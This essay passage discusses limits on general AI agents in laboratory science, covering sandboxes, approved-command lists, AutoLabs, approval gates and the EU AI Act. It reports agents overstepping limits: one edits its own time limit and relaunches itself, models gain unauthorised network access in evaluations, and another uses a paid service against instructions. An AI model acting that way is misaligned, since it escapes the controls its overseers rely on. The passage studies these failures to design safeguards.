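None of the four premises is about misuse, and a narrow tool can satisfy them all and still be dangerous. In 2022, researchers from the American drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and their colleagues described an experiment with a program the company used to design medicines. The program generates molecules on a computer and scores them, normally deducting points for predicted toxicity. For a conference on the security risks of new science, the team changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity added points instead.

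In less than six hours, the program produced about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons and new designs. The researchers made none of them. They had worked on drug discovery for years and wrote that they had hardly considered how someone might misuse their programs.

The program did one kind of analysis for a scientific purpose, and its output was a list. Its users set its goal, and it did exactly what they asked without malfunctioning. Better alignment with those users would have changed nothing, because the danger came from their request.

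Turning a design program's list of molecules into a weapon would still be difficult. The predictions may be wrong, and someone would have to make, store and handle the substance, which takes skill and equipment that the program doesn't provide. A general agent could in principle help with more of these steps, since it can search the literature, explain a procedure and suggest why an attempt failed.

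Aguirre argues that a capable AI system that obeys anyone would remove an obstacle to making chemical weapons. A rich person who wants one today could try to hire a team of chemists, but would have to find them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal and wrong. Many would refuse, and some would call the police.

One advantage of general models over narrow tools is that their developers can train them to refuse dangerous requests and can run filters that block the rest. The drug-design program couldn't refuse, because it received a scoring rule and had no information about why anyone wanted the result. But filters sometimes block honest users too, as when one blocked ordinary image analysis in BIABench.

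Aguirre thinks improved versions of these safeguards may be enough as long as companies control access to their systems. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download and modify, users can usually remove the safeguards. Anyone with a copy of a narrow program's code can also reverse the score. A group that already has skilled chemists might gain more from a narrow program, while someone without any expertise would gain more from a general agent that had lost its safeguards.

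## Placing limits on a general agent used in science

A bounded agent is one whose available actions people have limited with software or approval steps that the agent cannot change. Instructions alone don't limit the available actions. For example, an agent whose prompt forbids deleting files can still delete them. If an administrator write-protects the files, the agent can't delete them even if the model misreads or forgets its instructions.

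Even a tightly bounded agent can attempt actions that a narrow tool cannot. BLAST cannot delete a file because nobody wrote code for that. The model in a bounded agent can still write the delete command, so someone must have thought to add a barrier beforehand, and the barrier must block the command every time. Such barriers also do little to prevent wrong results, since a sandboxed agent can still name the wrong gene.

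### Time, storage and network access

In 2024, the AI Scientist's developers advised other users to run it in a container, a kind of sandbox that gives a program its own restricted files and resources. They also recommended capping storage and blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar. The storage cap would have stopped the run that filled nearly a terabyte with checkpoints. A container would have kept the script that relaunched itself away from the rest of the computer, although the container also needs a cap on the number of processes. The developers did not recommend having the harness enforce the time limit, the obvious remedy for an agent that edits the limit in its own experiment file.

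Each of these limits also blocks some useful work. A quota of 50 gigabytes would have limited the checkpoints, but the studies in BixBench3 have an average of 67 gigabytes of raw data, so an agent with that quota could not load a study of average size. A time limit stops a runaway process, but it also stops a sound experiment that is slow. The laboratory can raise either limit, but then a person has to estimate beforehand how much storage or time the work will need.

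If an agent has no network connection, staff have to download data and install software for it. Letting it access only certain websites is a compromise, but it doesn't stop all leaks. For example, an agent that can search Semantic Scholar could put confidential data into a search query.

A network limit also works only if someone sets it up correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models reached the internet because of a configuration error in an outside party's test environment. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, which left the network limit as the main restriction on them.

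### AutoLabs and approved commands

A laboratory can also restrict an agent to a list of approved commands. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, which prepares experiments for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses, mixes and heats chemicals in small vials. A scientist and an engineer can take weeks to work out the robot's instructions for a new experiment, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

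With AutoLabs, the scientist describes the experiment in plain language. A supervisor agent passes parts of the job to five others, which clarify the request, calculate quantities, arrange the vials, add steps such as heating, and write the procedure in a fixed format. Ordinary code then translates the procedure into the robot's file. Panapitiya and colleagues used code for this step because language models still make mistakes in such files, whereas rule-based code gets the format right. The models can therefore specify only operations that the format covers, such as adding a chemical, setting a temperature or moving liquid between plates.

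The project also shows why instructions are a weaker limit. The models received the robot's rules in their prompt, but could lose track of them in a long conversation. Some versions kept splitting the water for a vial across several steps, despite instructions not to in both the prompt and a later round of checks. This was only inefficient, but a model could fail to follow a safety instruction in the same way.

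A correctly formatted file can still contain the wrong chemistry. One test experiment used a 28 percent ammonia solution, but the agent entered only "ammonia" into its calculation tool, without the percentage, and the tool returned the wrong concentration. AutoLabs has another language model check the procedure. This reduced errors in the tests, but because the checker is also a language model, it does not enforce a fixed limit.

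In *Inside AutoLabs*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) writes that a person also reviews the procedure before the robot runs it. In the tests, an engineer who knew the robot well improved the results considerably but overlooked several mistakes, including missing stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that such details are easy to miss when a reviewer is concentrating on the chemicals. Three data scientists and software engineers without the relevant expertise also answered AutoLabs' questions. On the easier experiments, the resulting procedures were less accurate than those AutoLabs produced when told to use its best judgement.

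AutoLabs remained useful under the restrictions because its main job is to save the weeks spent translating experiments for the robot, which doesn't require unrestricted control of the robot. But it writes the whole procedure beforehand, so it cannot adjust the procedure if a reaction goes wrong halfway through. It is also less finished than PNNL's announcement suggests. PNNL reports that AutoLabs successfully translated all five test experiments, but Rock-Torcivia reports that the robot fully carried out only two.

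### The Model Hardware Standard

AutoLabs works with one robot, whereas the Model Hardware Standard, from the AI company Anthropic, is meant to let agents operate any device with a programming interface. Anthropic released it to a first group of users on 27 August 2026, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

The standard adds a driver to each device, software that translates between the device and a computer. The driver has simple commands to read a value, such as the current temperature, or write one, such as a new target temperature. The device's owner describes the device in ordinary language, including facts that aren't in the code, like the weight of a robot arm. According to Anthropic, the driver turns this description into a reference file that lists what the agent can measure, what it can adjust and which safety limits apply.

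The furnace in the earlier example has a lining that cracks above 620 °C, and a driver could protect it by rejecting any higher temperature. But if the chemist takes this limit for granted and leaves it out, the agent gets no warning. The Lausanne team similarly left mechanical strain out of the tokamak controller's reward.

The protection also depends on where the limit is enforced. Anthropic writes that the reference file lists the limits that "will be enforced", but does not say which component enforces them. A limit inside the device holds even if the agent can change every file on the laboratory's computer, while one in a driver on that computer holds only if the agent cannot edit the driver. The same problem arose with the AI Scientist's experiment file.

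Agents can also combine commands from several devices in a script. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, watched the beam through a camera and repeated this until it had learned the effect of its adjustments. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser without further decisions by the model. Such a script is in effect a new narrow tool. A person can read and test it before reusing it, which is much harder with an agent that decides each step as it goes.

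The standard is mainly meant to give agents more equipment to use, and limits are one part of it. Anthropic reports that connecting a laboratory's devices now takes hours or minutes instead of weeks or months. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran experiments on the effects of different doses about three times as fast as before. These are early results that the company and its partners chose to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that the work still needs expert oversight. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated errors caused by foam in the samples as software bugs until researchers corrected it. Anthropic plans to develop further safety evaluations with its partners during the preview.

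### One approval for a whole series of experiments

Having a person approve every physical step is safer than having them approve only once, but it can leave an instrument idle. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, tested a compromise at the University of Toronto. Their agent chose which samples to measure on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. Chemists had prepared 28 small reactions to find out which produced the most of an organic dye. Of these, 24 tested six oxidants at four strengths each, and four were controls.

 

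Before the agent could start, a researcher had to approve the goal, the measuring method, the permitted samples and the number of measurements, and separately switch the agent on. It then needed no further approval. The agent had no direct connection to the instrument, so it sent requests to other software, which checked them against the approved limits. During the longest period without a message from a researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. If each measurement had needed approval, none of those 13 could have started until somebody replied.

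The software refused or postponed 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched the agent on | 1 |
| The series of measurements already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent kept repeating the same call | 3 |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

Most of these refusals prevented wasted measurements and collisions between users. The agent never requested an unapproved method or went over its budget, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the barriers would hold against an agent that tried to get past them. The team did not test the emergency stop either. The checks don't assess whether an experiment is chemically dangerous, so the people who approve it have to do that.

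One limit did change outside the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving a maximum of 20 measurements, the researcher raised it to 30 so that every sample would be measured. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new maximum was entered directly into the database. The agent had no part in this, but a limit protects less than it appears to if people can change it without a check.

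Liu and colleagues then tested how limiting the number of measurements affects the agent's success. They replaced the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored result for whichever sample the agent chose, and ran 23 trials with Claude Opus 5. With one or two measurements, the agent never found the best reaction. With four, it succeeded in two of three trials, and with eight or more it always succeeded. Picking eight of the 28 samples at random would include the best one only 29 percent of the time.

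The agent typically reached the best reaction at about its seventh measurement. In the one trial that allowed all 28 measurements, it worked through the plate in order and didn't reach the best reaction until the 21st. A limit can therefore encourage an agent to choose more carefully, although one trial is weak evidence for this.

The Toronto system also records each tool call with its inputs and result. Keeping records hardly restricts an agent, but it doesn't prevent any action by itself. In PostTrainBench, an agent used a paid service against its instructions, and the log revealed this only afterward. Someone also has to read the records, and if outside auditors do, they may see unpublished research.

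### Safeguards before autonomy

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, argue that developers must put controlling risks before increasing autonomy. In a laboratory, a small error can have serious physical effects. An agent might follow every step of a synthesis correctly and still produce a toxic gas that an experienced chemist would have expected. Checking its final report would come too late, so they want safeguards to cover its actions as well as its output. They add that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one looks harmless. A malicious user could request several innocuous ingredients separately and then combine them.

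One proposal is to give agents a fixed list of possible actions. For example, AutoGPT, an early agent program, can let an agent read files but not write them. Other proposals are that a committee of experts approve each use of a critical tool and that users hold a licence, as drivers do. Agents would also start with well-understood, low-risk tasks and get more freedom as they met safety targets.

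The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) presents this argument alongside Bengio's proposal for Scientist AI. Bengio would build a system that doesn't act, while Tang and colleagues would keep the agent and restrict it.

One objection to tight limits is that they remove the reason for using an agent. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* predicts resistance to any rule against automating certain tasks, because such rules make research less efficient. Tang and colleagues concede that more thorough checks take more time. In the 2024 version of their article, *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, they hoped to improve safety without significantly reducing what agents can do. Neither version measures how much useful work the safeguards would block.

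In the comparison of two bacterial strains, the agent also searched the second strain's DNA and found 37 genes that the script had missed. If the approved list had contained only the script's own commands, the agent would have missed them too, while being slower, more expensive and less repeatable than the script.

But the laboratory could add the DNA search to the list with almost no risk, because it only reads data. Limits reduce an agent's usefulness much less when they apply to actions with lasting effects, such as deleting a file, sending data or heating a furnace, and leave the agent free to read and calculate. The Toronto agent, for example, could interpret the results freely but could act on the instrument in only one way.

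Restricting an agent to approved actions works less well when the research consists of trying new ones. The AI Scientist has to run code that nobody has approved, and a list of existing recipes would have ruled out the new recipe Co-Scientist developed for Google's furnace. A laboratory can still confine the code to a sandbox or cap the furnace's temperature, but it cannot foresee every harmful program or mixture.

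A stronger form of the reply is that if a job is narrow enough to limit tightly, a narrow tool may do it just as well. Liu and colleagues did not compare their agent with Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment, and they acknowledge that this method could also have exploited the pattern in the samples. Besides choosing samples, the agent interpreted the measurements and spotted failed ones. Whether that justifies using a general model will depend on the laboratory.

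### Purpose and narrowness in EU law

Laws can also set limits, but some of them rely on a system's purpose or narrowness instead of its action space. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has three provisions of this kind:

| Provision | Alignment program such as BLAST | Research agent built on a commercial language model |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion for scientific research, Article 2(6) | Probably not needed, because the program is not an AI system under the Act | May cover the agent, but not the commercial model inside it |
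| Exemption for narrow procedural tasks, Article 6(3) | Does not arise | Depends on the task, and only matters for uses the Act lists as high-risk |
| Definition of a general-purpose AI model, Article 3(63) | Not met | Met by the language model |

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". BLAST probably falls outside the Act anyway, because its introductory recitals leave out software that only follows rules written by people. The exclusion fits AlphaFold better, since AlphaFold is a trained network.

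A research agent combines a harness, which its developers may have built only for research, with a language model that another company sells for all kinds of work. The recitals add that other AI systems remain covered when people use them for research. An agent built specially for a laboratory could therefore be excluded while a general coding agent with the same model, permissions and experiment is not, even though both could delete the same files.

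This difference may matter little in practice, because the Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as hiring and university admissions. Ordinary laboratory research is not on the list. A laboratory might want its agent to have some of the limits that the high-risk rules require, such as automatic records and human oversight, but those rules generally won't apply to the agent.

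Article 6(3) exempts some listed uses if they pose no significant risk of harm, such as when the system performs only a "narrow procedural task". The recitals mention turning unstructured information into structured data and finding duplicate applications. Suppose a university has its research agent copy details from applications into a table. The task may well be narrow, but an agent with a command line could also alter the applications, whereas an alignment program adapted to find duplicates could only report matches. The word "narrow" describes the task rather than what the system can do, though a regulator might argue that the agent's permissions create a significant risk.

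The definition of a general-purpose model comes closer to distinguishing BLAST from an agent. It covers models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A commercial language model still meets this definition when a laboratory uses it only for biology. But the resulting duties, such as documenting the model, fall mainly on the company that provides it, and they don't determine which files or instruments a laboratory connects to the model.

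The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A laboratory that wants a storage quota, an external timer or an approval step for its research agent will usually have to set it up without waiting for the Act to require it.
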